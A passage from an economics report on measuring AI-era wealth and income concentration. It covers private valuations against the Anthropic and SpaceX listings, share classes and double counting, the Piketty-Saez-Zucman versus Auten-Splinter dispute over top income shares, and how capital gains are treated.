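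Investors are paying for profits they expect in the 2030s, so small changes in the forecast can greatly change what the shares are worth. PitchBook (2026) estimates that a value of $965 billion requires $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins of 40–50%. If margins stay below 35%, the value falls by 70–81%. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated the ten-year return for someone who bought at a $2 trillion valuation. If revenue next year is about $82 billion, the return is 2.2–4.5% a year, which is less than a US government bond pays, but it rises to 11.4–13.9% if revenue is $193 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

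Measures of AI wealth rely on the prices investors have paid for shares. For an unlisted company, the price is usually the one set in the latest funding round.

### From a funding round to a valuation

In a funding round, a company issues new shares and sells them to investors. The headline number is the post-money valuation:

post-money valuation = price of a new share × all shares, including the new ones

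Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026 raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The investors paid $589.01 per share, so the valuation implies about 1.64 billion shares. They bought less than 7% of the company, and the valuation applies their price to the other 93%.

But the shares are not all the same. New investors usually get preferred shares, which come with protections that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it closes down, the investors can take their money back before common shareholders get anything. If the company does well, the investors convert their preferred shares into common ones and share in the gains.

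Suppose founders and employees own 90 million common shares, and an investor pays $100 million for 10 million preferred shares with a right to get the $100 million back first. The price is $10 a share, so the post-money valuation is $1 billion. Now suppose someone will soon buy the whole company for either $1.5 billion or $50 million, with equal probability.

| Sale price | Investor gets | Founders and employees get | Per preferred share | Per common share |
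| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,500 million | $150 million | $1,350 million | $15 | $15 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| Average | $100 million | $675 million | $10 | $7.50 |

The investor paid a fair price, since the preferred shares are worth $100 million on average. But the company is worth only $775 million, so the post-money valuation is 29% too high. It values the common shares at $900 million when they are worth $675 million.

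*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, estimates the size of this error for 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev took the terms of each class of shares from the companies' legal filings. They then used an option-pricing model to find the company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid. The model works like the table above but covers a range of possible outcomes.

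Reported valuations averaged 48% above the model's values, and 14 were more than twice as high. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. With the corrected values, 65 of the 135 companies were no longer unicorns. Some investors had much stronger protections than the one in the example. 15% of the companies had guaranteed their newest investors a return if the company went public, and 30% had put them ahead of all other investors.

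These model estimates depend on how uncertain each company's future is assumed to be. They also rest on the assumption that the newest investors paid a fair price. If those investors overpaid in a boom, the true values were even lower.

Taking 48% off Anthropic's valuation would be a mistake. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists the main Series H shares as first in line for repayment, but only for the amount investors paid. Suppose all $65 billion came with those terms and someone then bought the company for half of $965 billion. The Series H investors would get back $65 billion instead of the $32.5 billion their stake would otherwise bring, and everyone else would get about 7% less. This right to be repaid first matters much less here than in the example because the company would still be worth several times what the new investors put in.

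### Other prices for the same shares

Some unlisted companies let employees sell shares to investors the company has chosen. These sales can be better evidence of the value of a founder's stake than a funding round, because the shares sold are often common shares. But the company usually sets the price and limits how much each person can sell, so the price may differ from an open-market price.

A second price comes from the tax rules for stock options. Employees can face extra tax if their options let them buy shares for less than the shares were worth when the options were granted. Companies therefore hire an appraiser, normally at least once a year, to value the common shares. The appraiser applies a discount for the protections that common shares lack and for the difficulty of selling them. Both the company and its staff prefer a low valuation because it makes the options cheaper to exercise.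 Like values on estate tax returns, these appraisals are probably best treated as a lower bound.

Investment funds that own unlisted shares have to estimate their value when they report to their own investors, and two funds can report different values for the same share. Many of these estimates follow the share price in the latest funding round, so they are less independent than they look. Companies also revalue their stakes. Amazon added $50.5 billion to the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Series H round took place in the same quarter, so the increase probably just reflects the new share price.

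Investors also trade some private shares among themselves. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that prices on these secondary markets in July 2026 implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion and OpenAI $908 billion. But hardly anyone was willing to sell Anthropic shares. Legal limits reduce trading further. Forge arranges trades only with the company's explicit approval, and Anthropic had warned people against selling without it. A price based on a handful of trades reflects what the keenest buyers would pay, and it could be well above what the founders would get if they all tried to sell.

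Convertible notes are the easiest holdings to value incorrectly. Amazon's notes convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The notes Amazon has not yet converted would give it about 1.54 billion more shares. At the conversion prices, those shares would total between $3 billion and $8 billion, but they were worth $128 billion at Anthropic's IPO price. A researcher who recorded the notes as ordinary loans would miss almost all of that value.

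### What happened when SpaceX and Anthropic listed

When a company lists on a stock exchange, its preferred shares usually convert into common ones, so founders' and outside investors' shares have the same market price. That makes a listing a rough test of earlier private valuations. If those valuations were much too high, the market price should be below them.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. This was 41% above the Series H price in May, which was $589.01, or $58.90 after adjusting for a ten-for-one split in September (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at about $97. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, still 25% above the Series H price, and then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*,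 2026).

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the two together at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX's stock market launch in June valued it at $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind. It closed its first day of trading above $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026), and passed $2.5 trillion the next trading day, according to the newspaper's *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading* (2026). Its value had therefore doubled from the February figure within about four months, and the $75 billion the company raised explains very little of the rise.

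Neither case suggests that private valuations of AI companies are too high, but both are weak tests. Companies choose when to list, and those whose value has collapsed rarely do. Several months also passed between the private price and the listing, so much of the difference could be real growth rather than an error in the private price. SpaceX's February value is especially doubtful because Musk controlled both sides of the deal, and nobody can separate the AI business from the rockets and satellites in the share price.

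The market price is not perfect either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering. That is only about 8% of its existing shares. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If he is right, the price could fall as existing owners start to sell.

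A stock market listing can distort the trend in a wealth series even when every price is right. If the series uses the last funding round's price until the company lists, months of gains will appear in a single quarter.

### $1.3 trillion, $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion?

On Anthropic's first day of trading, news reports gave three different valuations. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gave $1.5 trillion, based on the offering price. Constantin reported more than $2 trillion at the opening price. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) reported $1.3 trillion at the closing price. Together, the first and last figures suggest that the company lost $200 billion of value on a day when its shares rose 17%.

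The reports used different share counts. The size and percentage of Amazon's stake suggest that about 13.3 billion shares existed after the offering. A fully diluted count, which adds shares that people have a right to receive later, is about 18 billion.

| Anthropic share price | Value of 13.3 billion shares | Value of 18 billion shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83.00 (offering) | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
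| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.48 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $97.00 (first close) | $1.29 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $73.85 (low in the following week) | $0.98 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| $106.45 (close on 30 November) | $1.42 trillion | $1.92 trillion |

*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the same problem a week earlier, when one price range of $70 to $78 led to headline figures from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion.

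Post-money valuations normally use the larger share count. A researcher who compares Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May with its $1.3 trillion value after listing would see a gain of 35%, even though the share price rose 65%. The best way to estimate a founder's wealth is to multiply the founder's own shares by the share price, without using the company's total value.

### Who owns Anthropic

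The October filing lists about 240 million shares for each of the seven co-founders, including some options and stock units that vest within 60 days. Together they have 1.69 billion, or roughly 10% of the fully diluted total. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the large corporate stakes from the final prospectus. The table values the main disclosed stakes at the offering price.

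| Holder | Shares (billion) | Value at $83 ($ billion) | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven co-founders | 1.69 | 140 | The founders, until they give shares away |
| Amazon, shares | 1.94 | 161 | Amazon's shareholders |
| Amazon, unconverted notes | 1.54 | 128 | Amazon's shareholders |
| Google | 1.77 | 147 | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 | 70 | No household owns it |

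These disclosures are far better than anything available for an unlisted company, but they still leave out some very large fortunes. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since it began and many people call him a co-founder, but the ownership table does not include him. If his stake is like the others', the table omits a fortune of around $20 billion.

Employees' stock is a bigger gap. The two share counts differ by about 4.7 billion shares, and Amazon's notes account for only 1.5 billion of them. If most of the rest is employees' options and unvested stock, it was worth something like $260 billion at the offering price. That overstates employees' wealth, because they have to pay to exercise their options. An option to buy an $83 share for $5 is worth about $78. Unvested stock is also partly pay for future work, since employees who leave early lose it. Still, leaving out all unvested stock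 seems wrong, because someone who will receive $10 million of shares if she stays three more months is much richer than a colleague with no shares coming.

### Stakes that researchers could count twice

Amazon and Google owned 28% of Anthropic when it listed, and their stakes were worth $308 billion. A researcher who adds up the stock market values of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Anthropic counts that $308 billion twice, because the share prices of Amazon and Alphabet should already reflect it. Counting households' shares in Amazon and Alphabet, but not those companies' own stakes in Anthropic, avoids this error.

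Much of Anthropic's value goes to the owners of Amazon and Alphabet, who include pension funds and millions of people with index funds. These owners are still richer than average, but Anthropic's gains are much less concentrated than its founders' fortunes would suggest. Chip and cloud companies added to this indirect ownership at the listing by buying $26 billion of shares in a private placement. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, and Microsoft was among the smaller buyers, according to Technopolis News.

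Profits can cause another kind of double counting. Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 include $62.9 billion of gains from its stakes in unlisted companies, mainly Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. Valuing Amazon at 25 times its profit without removing these gains would add almost $1.6 trillion to its value for a one-off increase of $63 billion.

Nonprofits hold some of the largest AI stakes. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit foundation with about 26% of the company and Microsoft with about 27%. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion. At that price, the foundation's stake would be worth up to $325 billion, depending on how much later funding rounds have diluted it. The foundation's stake is not household wealth, so researchers should exclude it from both the wealth of the top 1% and total household wealth.

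Pledged shares count as their owner's wealth until the owner hands them over, because a pledge does not change who owns them today. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, that comes to about $112 billion of the seven founders' $140 billion. Giving it away would lower the top 1%'s share of US household wealth by only about 0.04 percentage points.

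Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already given away some of his shares. The ownership table lists 245 million shares under his name, but 4.6 million of them belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He still votes those shares. A researcher who used the filing's total would overstate his wealth by about $380 million.

### Voting control is not wealth

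Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what each one can do:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company that the co-founders organized | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
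| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share gives the founders a majority of votes on most questions other than the trust's board seats, but it pays no dividends, so it adds nothing to their measured wealth. If they gave away 80% of their other shares, they would lose most of their wealth, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of those votes. Amazon and Google hold $308 billion of stock but have almost no votes.

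A top wealth share doesn't measure voting control, so someone worried that AI might put a few people in charge of very powerful companies would have to measure voting rights separately. Anthropic's filings make that possible for one company, but its tax returns and the Fed's surveys would not.

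## The dispute over top income shares

Income should be easier to measure than the value of an unlisted AI company, because Americans report it to the tax authorities every year. Economists on both sides of the main dispute accept the reported figures. Excluding capital gains, the top 1%'s share of the income on tax returns rose from 8.0% in 1979 to 17.6% in 2019.

Tax returns covered only about 58% of national income in 2019. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (PSZ) and Auten and Splinter (AS) both add the rest, which includes retained profits and investment income inside pension funds, but they disagree about who receives it.

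| Top 1% share of national income | 1979 | 2019 | Rise (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretax, PSZ | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| Pretax, AS | 9.4% | 13.8% | 4.4 |
| Posttax, PSZ | 8.5% | 15.1% | 6.6 |
| Posttax, AS | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.4 |

The two estimates of the pretax rise since 1979 differ by 3.8 points, almost twice the gap measured from 1960. In their Brookings primer on the debate, Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe find it remarkable that two teams using the same concept of income reach such different results.

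### Why tax returns alone exaggerate the rise

Auten and Splinter have good reason to distrust the raw tax-return figures. In 1986, Congress cut the top personal tax rate from 50% to 28%, below the new 34% rate on company profits. Before then, many business owners saved tax by keeping profits inside a C-corporation, where they did not appear on a personal return. Afterwards, many switched to partnerships and S-corporations, whose profits do appear on their owners' returns. An owner's reported income could therefore jump even if the business earned no more.

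Auten and Splinter (2024) point out in *Income Inequality in the United States* that a third of the rise in the top 1%'s share of reported income between 1962 and 2019 came in the years just before and after this reform. Adding the profits that C-corporations kept raises the top 1%'s share by 2.3 points in 1960 but only 0.7 points in 2019, so the long-run rise is smaller.

Falling marriage rates also inflate the raw figures. Between 1960 and 2019, the marriage rate on tax returns fell from 67% to 37%, but in the top 1% it fell only from 90% to 85%. Auten and Splinter put an equal number of people in each percentile instead of an equal number of tax units, which lowers the 2019 share by 2.9 points. They also rank families by income divided by the square root of family size, which adds back 1.3 points.

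PSZ split each couple's income equally between the spouses, which has a similar effect. Marriage therefore helps explain why both series differ from the raw tax data, but not why they differ from each other. Piketty and colleagues do object that AS rank families by income adjusted for family size but then add up their unadjusted income. Suppose a family of four has $900,000. AS rank it as if it had $450,000, below a single person with $500,000. If the cut-off for the top 1% lies between those two figures, the family's whole $900,000 counts as income of the bottom 99%.

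Benefits from employers and the government have grown too. Employer-paid insurance rose from 1% of national income in 1960 to 5% in 2019, and government transfers from 5% to 16%. Counting the transfers lowers AS's top 1% share by 0.7 percentage points in 1979 and 1.7 in 2019. Auten and Splinter estimate that the real income of the bottom half rose by more than a third before tax between 1979 and 2019, and by two-thirds after taxes and transfers.

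The rise in the top income share from 8.0% to 17.6% leaves out retained profits, employers' benefits and transfers. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (PSZ) count these too, and their pretax top share still rises by 8.2 points.

### The eight differences

In their August 2026 comment, Piketty and colleagues trace about three-quarters of the gap between the two series to eight items. The first six in the table affect pretax income, and the last two affect only posttax income.

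| Item | % of national income, 2019 | Who gets it in AS | Who gets it in PSZ | Top 1%'s part, AS | Top 1%'s part, PSZ | Gap in 2019 share (points) | Gap in rise since 1979 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 2.2 | Mostly sole proprietors | Partners | 11% | 65% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| S-corporations' tax-exempt income | 1.7 | Owners of C-corporations | Owners of S-corporations | 28% | 56% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
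| Tax evasion | 4.6 | People with the kinds of returns on which audits find evasion | People who report the same kind of income | 11% | 28% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pension funds' investment income | 6.7 | Everyone with a pension | People whose pensions have assets behind them | 6% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Retained earnings | 3.1 | Mainly people with dividends | Shareholders, by estimated wealth | 28% | 33% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
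| Consumption taxes | 6.6 | Consumers | Everyone, in proportion to income | 7% | 19% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Government consumption | 15.7 | Half equally per person, half by income | Everyone, in proportion to income | 6% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Government deficit | −3.6 | Federal taxpayers | Everyone, in proportion to income | 18% | 15% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each of the eight items lowers the top 1%'s share in AS relative to PSZ. If AS used PSZ's rules for all eight, its estimate of the top 1%'s posttax share would rise by 5.3 percentage points between 1979 and 2019 instead of 1.4.

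### Partnerships and their depreciation

Suppose a partnership buys a $10 million machine that loses about $1 million of value a year over ten years. The partnership earns $6 million before depreciation, so its actual profit is $5 million. But if tax law lets it deduct the whole $10 million at once, it reports a $4 million loss to its partners. The $9 million difference is excess depreciation.

In 2019, American partnerships deducted $589 billion of depreciation and similar costs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, estimates that their assets lost only $178 billion in value. The $411 billion excess equaled 2.2% of national income, up from a negligible amount in 1980. About half of it came from writing off equipment and other investments immediately.

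Much of the rest came from apartment buildings, intangible assets and other property that owners can write off for tax purposes faster than it loses value. Owners of a sports team, for example, can write off its contracts and brand over 15 years. Steve Ballmer bought the Los Angeles Clippers for $2 billion in 2014 and reported about $700 million of losses from these write-offs by 2018.

PSZ first use the excess to cancel the losses that partners report on their personal returns, which took 45% of it in 2019. They then divide the rest among partners in proportion to their reported profits. This gives 65% of the total to the top 1%.

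AS combine partnerships with sole proprietorships and divide the excess mostly in proportion to the depreciation that appears on personal tax returns. But a partnership deducts most of its depreciation on its own return and passes only the net result to its partners, so personal returns mainly show the depreciation of sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers who own their cars. Piketty and colleagues calculate from AS's code that AS allocate 78% of the excess in proportion to sole proprietors' deductions, 17% in proportion to deductions from S-corporations, and 5% in proportion to deductions from partnerships. Yet sole proprietors as a group had no excess depreciation in 2019. Under this rule, the top 1% gets 11% of the total.

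This difference accounts for the 1.2-point gap in the table. The two rules assign $220 billion to different people, which is roughly $90,000 for each adult in the top 1%.

PSZ's 65% is uncertain too. Law firms make large profits but own few machines, so allocating excess depreciation in proportion to profits probably gives lawyers too much of it. Some partnerships also belong to pension funds or listed companies, whose owners are less rich than typical partners. Piketty and colleagues varied both assumptions, and in one test gave nearly all of the untaxed income to partners who report losses. The top 1%'s share of the untaxed income stayed between 55% and 72%. At 55%, the gap with AS would still be about 1 point.

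AS used to treat this untaxed income as tax evasion. After Saez and Zucman objected in 2020, AS began to allocate it separately, but the top 1% gets only about 10–15% of it under either method. In July 2024, Piketty and colleagues called the new rule "an error". AS replied in 2025. According to the abstract on Splinter's website, the AS approach fits the actual distribution of partnership depreciation better, and PSZ's replacement figures are back-of-the-envelope estimates. The August 2026 version of Piketty and colleagues' paper drops the word "error" but calls the rule indefensible. There seems to be no published reply to that version yet.

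Data on which partners' firms claim the most depreciation would help but not settle the matter, because partnership returns record the deduction but not the real loss of value, and researchers can't trace every partnership to its final owners. Still, PSZ have the better argument. The right figure could well be below 65%, but it is hard to see why most of the income that partnerships earned should be assigned to people who are not partners.

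### The other pretax items

S-corporations raise a similar problem. They also have untaxed income, mostly from depreciation, and AS divide it among the owners of C-corporations, who include millions of people with pensions. PSZ's rule looks more sensible because S-corporations belong to individuals. The effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because the BEA has since revised its figures. The revision lowers this income from 1.7% to 1.0% of national income and the effect on the top share from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points.

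The disagreement about pension funds' investment income is over pensions that governments have promised their workers without setting aside enough money to pay them. AS count these promises when they divide up investment income, so they credit Illinois schoolteachers with part of Amazon's profits even if the teachers' pension plan owns no shares. That looks like a mistake, since a promise without assets earns nothing. But AS had earlier found a mistake in PSZ's original series, which counted transfers between retirement accounts as income. Saez and Zucman corrected this only in 2020.

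The profits that C-corporations keep are harder to allocate. For shares that people own directly, AS allocate three-quarters of these profits in proportion to dividends and one-quarter in proportion to realized capital gains. Like capitalization, this rule can miss owners whose companies pay no dividends. PSZ instead estimate who owns the shares and adjust the result to match the *Forbes* 400. About $16 billion of company profits in 2019 belonged to Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg, but AS's rule assigns them almost none of it. This difference accounts for nearly half of the 0.2-point gap for this item.

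Auten and Splinter answer that their results barely change under other assumptions, and that capital gains and retained earnings tend to even out in the long run. But they may not even out for a founder who never sells their shares. Piketty and colleagues accept that this item is open to legitimate disagreement because there is little data on who owns American companies.

National income includes sales taxes and tariffs, although no worker or owner earns them. If a retired woman lives on Social Security and pays $1,000 of sales tax, AS add $1,000 to her pretax income, while PSZ scale up everyone's income by the same percentage. AS's rule has the odd result that raising tariffs lowers pretax inequality, because the tariffs count as extra income for the shoppers who pay them. PSZ's original series also tried to distribute these taxes, but they changed the method in 2022.

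### Tax evasion and the audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people hide. Auten and Splinter use these audits from 1988 to 2013. They sort tax returns into 11 groups by reported income, including two for negative income, and add income to some returns in each group based on what the auditors found. They then add more for evasion that the auditors probably missed.

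This has an advantage over assuming that people hide income in proportion to what they report. The audits found that returns with business losses account for a significant part of hidden business income, and an owner who reports a loss may have a high or low true income. According to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), Splinter argued that AS's method agrees with the audit studies in five ways and PSZ's method in none of them.

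But the audits are weakest for the businesses rich people own. If a partnership reports $100 of income and $70 belongs to one partner, the auditors check that he declared his $70. They typically don't check whether the partnership really earned only $100. The IRS roughly triples the amount of evasion its auditors detect to estimate the total, but multiplying can't recover income where the auditors barely looked. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, say that AS never challenged this basic point.

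Results from an older IRS study by Andrew Johns and Joel Slemrod imply that 17.8% of hidden income in 2001 went to the top 1%, compared with 12.5% in AS and 26.3% in PSZ. That is closer to AS, but the study relied on the same kind of audit. A 2025 study by Splinter, William Gorman and Jamie McGuire also relies on this kind of audit, and it found noncompliance rates four times higher in the poorest fifth than in the top 1%.

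John Iselin and Daniel Reck asked what fraction of their income the top 1% hide compared with everyone else. For pass-through businesses, they think a plausible ratio is between 0.3 and 1.0 and that it has been constant over time. Under these assumptions, hidden income adds 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to the rise in the top 1%'s pretax share between 1962 and 2019, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Iselin and Reck*. PSZ's method adds 0.6 points, which is within this range, and AS's method subtracts 0.3. If the comparison uses only the kinds of income that belong on tax returns, the range is −0.1 to 0.8 points, and both PSZ's estimate of 1.0 and AS's of −0.7 fall outside it.

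Reck has also written papers with Zucman, so the assessment is not entirely independent. AS responded to a 2024 version, saying that it misrepresents their method and criticizes an approach they had already replaced.

Auten and Splinter attribute the largest part of their gap with PSZ, 2.0 percentage points in 2014, to underreported business income. Piketty and colleagues say this figure mixes evasion with legal write-offs. Evasion alone mainly affects the level of the top share, so better audits of partnerships would probably do little to settle the dispute over its rise since 1979.

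### Counting public spending as income

AS's posttax series allocates half of public spending on things like defence and schools equally to every person, about $4,500 each in 2019, and the other half in proportion to people's after-tax income.

Auten and Splinter defend the split by arguing, as economists did as early as 1977, that people benefit from public services partly in equal amounts and partly in proportion to their income. They also cite evidence that supports dividing education spending equally. PSZ instead assume that public spending has no effect on inequality. Auten and Splinter's split lowers the rise in the top 1%'s share by 0.8 points, even though this spending did not grow as a share of national income, because equal payments reduce inequality more when inequality is higher.

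The two sides also allocate the deficit differently. AS treat it as a future tax and divide it in proportion to current federal taxes, which fall heavily on the rich. PSZ reduce everyone's income by the same percentage, because nobody knows who will eventually pay.

These two choices are about definitions, and better data would not settle them. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, use the dispute to revisit the basic questions of what income is and how to measure inequality. Counting a share of the defence budget as income seems odd when measuring how much money people have to spend, but it makes more sense when measuring who benefits from the whole economy, including the public sector.

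### Comparisons with other evidence

Auten and Splinter list several studies with results like theirs. One, using the Survey of Consumer Finances, found that the top 1%'s income share rose by 3 points between 1988 and 2012, compared with 4 points in AS. They also cite the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates that the top 1%'s share before tax rose from 9% in 1979 to 16% in 2019. But that 7-point rise is closer to PSZ's 8.2 than to AS's 4.4. The comparison is rough, since the Budget Office counts realized capital gains and both PSZ and AS leave them out.

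AS's results on income from capital are harder to accept. They imply that the top 1%'s share of all capital income fell from almost 30% in the 1960s to about 20% in 2019, while the main estimates of wealth concentration rose. Splinter wrote in 2023 that AS's estimates are "broadly consistent with increasing top wealth shares", according to Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). The wealthiest people are not always those with the highest incomes, so the two trends could differ somewhat, but only a large shift between these groups would make the trends move in opposite directions.

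Splinter also wrote that other assumptions change AS's top 1% shares very little. That result depends on which assumptions are tested and whether several are changed at once. Each of PSZ's six pretax corrections changes the 2019 share by at most 1.2 percentage points, but together they change it by 3.7 points.

AS have since extended their series to 2022. Both the pretax and posttax shares of the top 1% rose by about another percentage point after 2019, according to the abstract on Splinter's website. The top share has therefore been rising recently even in the series with the smaller increase. Most of the AI boom came after 2022, so the extended series covers little of it.

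For pretax income, the evidence favours PSZ on the trend, mainly because their treatment of partnerships and S-corporations is more convincing. Those two items explain about 40% of the difference in the estimated rise since 1979. The size of the rise is less certain, and PSZ's treatment of tax evasion may somewhat overstate the level of the top 1%'s share.

### Why data centres could widen the gap

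The dispute over depreciation could grow with AI, because data centres need a lot of expensive equipment that businesses can write off quickly. The 2017 tax law, a recent precedent, raised the immediate write-off for new equipment from 50% to 100% of its cost. Partnerships' excess depreciation grew from 1.4% of national income in 2014 to 2.2% in 2019, and its contribution to the gap between PSZ and AS grew from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The 100% write-off later began to phase out, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored it permanently for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, including the servers and chips in data centres.

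Suppose partnerships buy $100 billion of servers that last five years. They deduct the full $100 billion in the first year, but the servers lose about $20 billion of value, so excess depreciation is about $80 billion. If PSZ and AS divide that $80 billion as they did in 2019, they disagree about who received $43 billion. With a national income of $25 trillion, that adds about 0.17 percentage points to the gap between their top 1% shares.

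The effect reverses if the partnerships stop buying servers. In each of the next four years, the servers lose another $20 billion of value and the partnerships have nothing left to deduct. If they instead buy $100 billion of servers every year, deductions and real depreciation eventually match, so the excess lasts only while spending grows. With growth of 30% a year, a partnership that spends $100 billion this year deducts about $37 billion more than its servers' real depreciation. The two series would therefore stay apart during a long AI boom and move closer together in a slump.

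All of this assumes that partnerships own the equipment. There seem to be no published figures on how much of it they own. The biggest builders of data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, are C-corporations. Private investment funds also finance data centres, often through partnerships. But these funds' investors include pension funds and insurers, so less than 65% of the hidden income may go to the top 1%.

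When a C-corporation writes off servers quickly, the national accounts undo the effect on its profit, just as they do for a partnership. Most of the restored profit then counts as retained earnings, which the two series allocate similarly. PSZ assign 33% of retained earnings to the top 1% and AS assign 28%, so for the same $80 billion their estimates of the top 1%'s income would differ by only $4 billion.

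The estimates can therefore depend more on the legal form of the business that owns the profit than on how rich the business's owners are. If the $80 billion of hidden profit belonged to a partnership instead of a C-corporation, but ultimately went to the same people, the part attributed to the top 1% would rise from 33% to 65% in PSZ and fall from 28% to 11% in AS.

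## Whether rising share prices count as concentration

The PSZ and AS income series leave out capital gains, apart from the profits that companies keep. AI has so far made people rich mostly through rising share prices, so this omission may matter more for AI than anything the two teams disagree about.

### One founder, three incomes

Suppose a founder's shares rise in value from $1 billion to $2 billion in one year. She sells $10 million of them, which cost her almost nothing. Her part of the company's profit is $30 million, and the company keeps all of it. She takes no salary.

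| Income concept | What counts | Her income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income with realized gains | The gain on the shares she sold | $10 million |
| National income with retained earnings | Her part of the company's profit | $30 million |
| Income with all gains as they accrue | The whole rise in value | $1 billion |

The $1 billion already includes the $30 million, since retained profits raise the share price.

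The broadest concept of income, which economists call Haig-Simons income, is the most that someone could spend in a year and still end up as rich as they started. It can be negative. If an investor's shares fall from $2 billion to $1 billion in a year, her income for that year is about minus $1 billion, even if her spending doesn't change.

### Estimating gains that nobody reports

*The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) finds that Americans accrued $116 trillion of capital gains between 1954 and 2021 but reported $20 trillion on their tax returns. Of the unreported gains, about $72 trillion was unrealized, and most of the rest belonged to pension funds and nonprofits, which don't pay tax on their gains.

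To find out who received these gains, they used internal tax records for 2002 to 2021, with a sample of roughly 300,000 returns a year. Their method has three steps:

1. Link people to their assets. This includes following businesses and rental buildings through chains of partnerships that own other partnerships.
2. Estimate what the assets are worth. For homes, they divide the owner's property tax by the local tax rate. They value private businesses as Campbell and Robbins did, from sales of similar firms, and listed shares as Smith and colleagues did, from dividends and realized gains.
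3. Multiply each asset's value by its price growth, after inflation.

Gains vary so much from year to year that the main results use five-year averages. In 2008 alone, the average person lost about $60,000.

The top 1% received 45.3% of all gains over the period, and the top 10% received 75.7%. Including gains raises the top 1%'s share of income from 18% to 21.0%. The increase is only 3 points because gains averaged about $11,000 per person per year, compared with $71,000 of other income. Gains on shares and private businesses raise the top share, while gains on homes and pensions lower it. A boom in AI shares should therefore raise the top share more than a housing boom of the same size.

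Part of the 45.3% arises because Campbell and colleagues include gains when they rank people, so someone with an ordinary salary and a huge gain counts as part of the top 1%. Under a ranking that ignores gains, the top 1% received 37.7% of gains and 20.5% of income including gains.

The biggest weakness of these estimates is that they had to use the same percentage gain for everyone's shares. Local data were available for homes, and allowing tax rates and price growth to differ between places raised the top 1%'s share of housing gains from 8.8% to 15.2%. The error for shares could be larger, since share prices differ much more between companies than house prices do between towns.

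The method would also miss almost all of the founder's $1 billion. Smith and colleagues' method implied a multiple of 3.7 for 2016, so if her company is listed, her $10 million of realized gains would imply a stake of only $37 million. If share prices rose 20% on average that year, her estimated gain would be about $7 million. This is the right concept for measuring gains like hers, but researchers can't yet apply it to individual founders with the available data.

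### Why did the price rise?

Some economists doubt that all gains should count as income in the first place. Their argument starts from the standard formula for what an asset is worth:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P = D/r, if the payout D is the same every year

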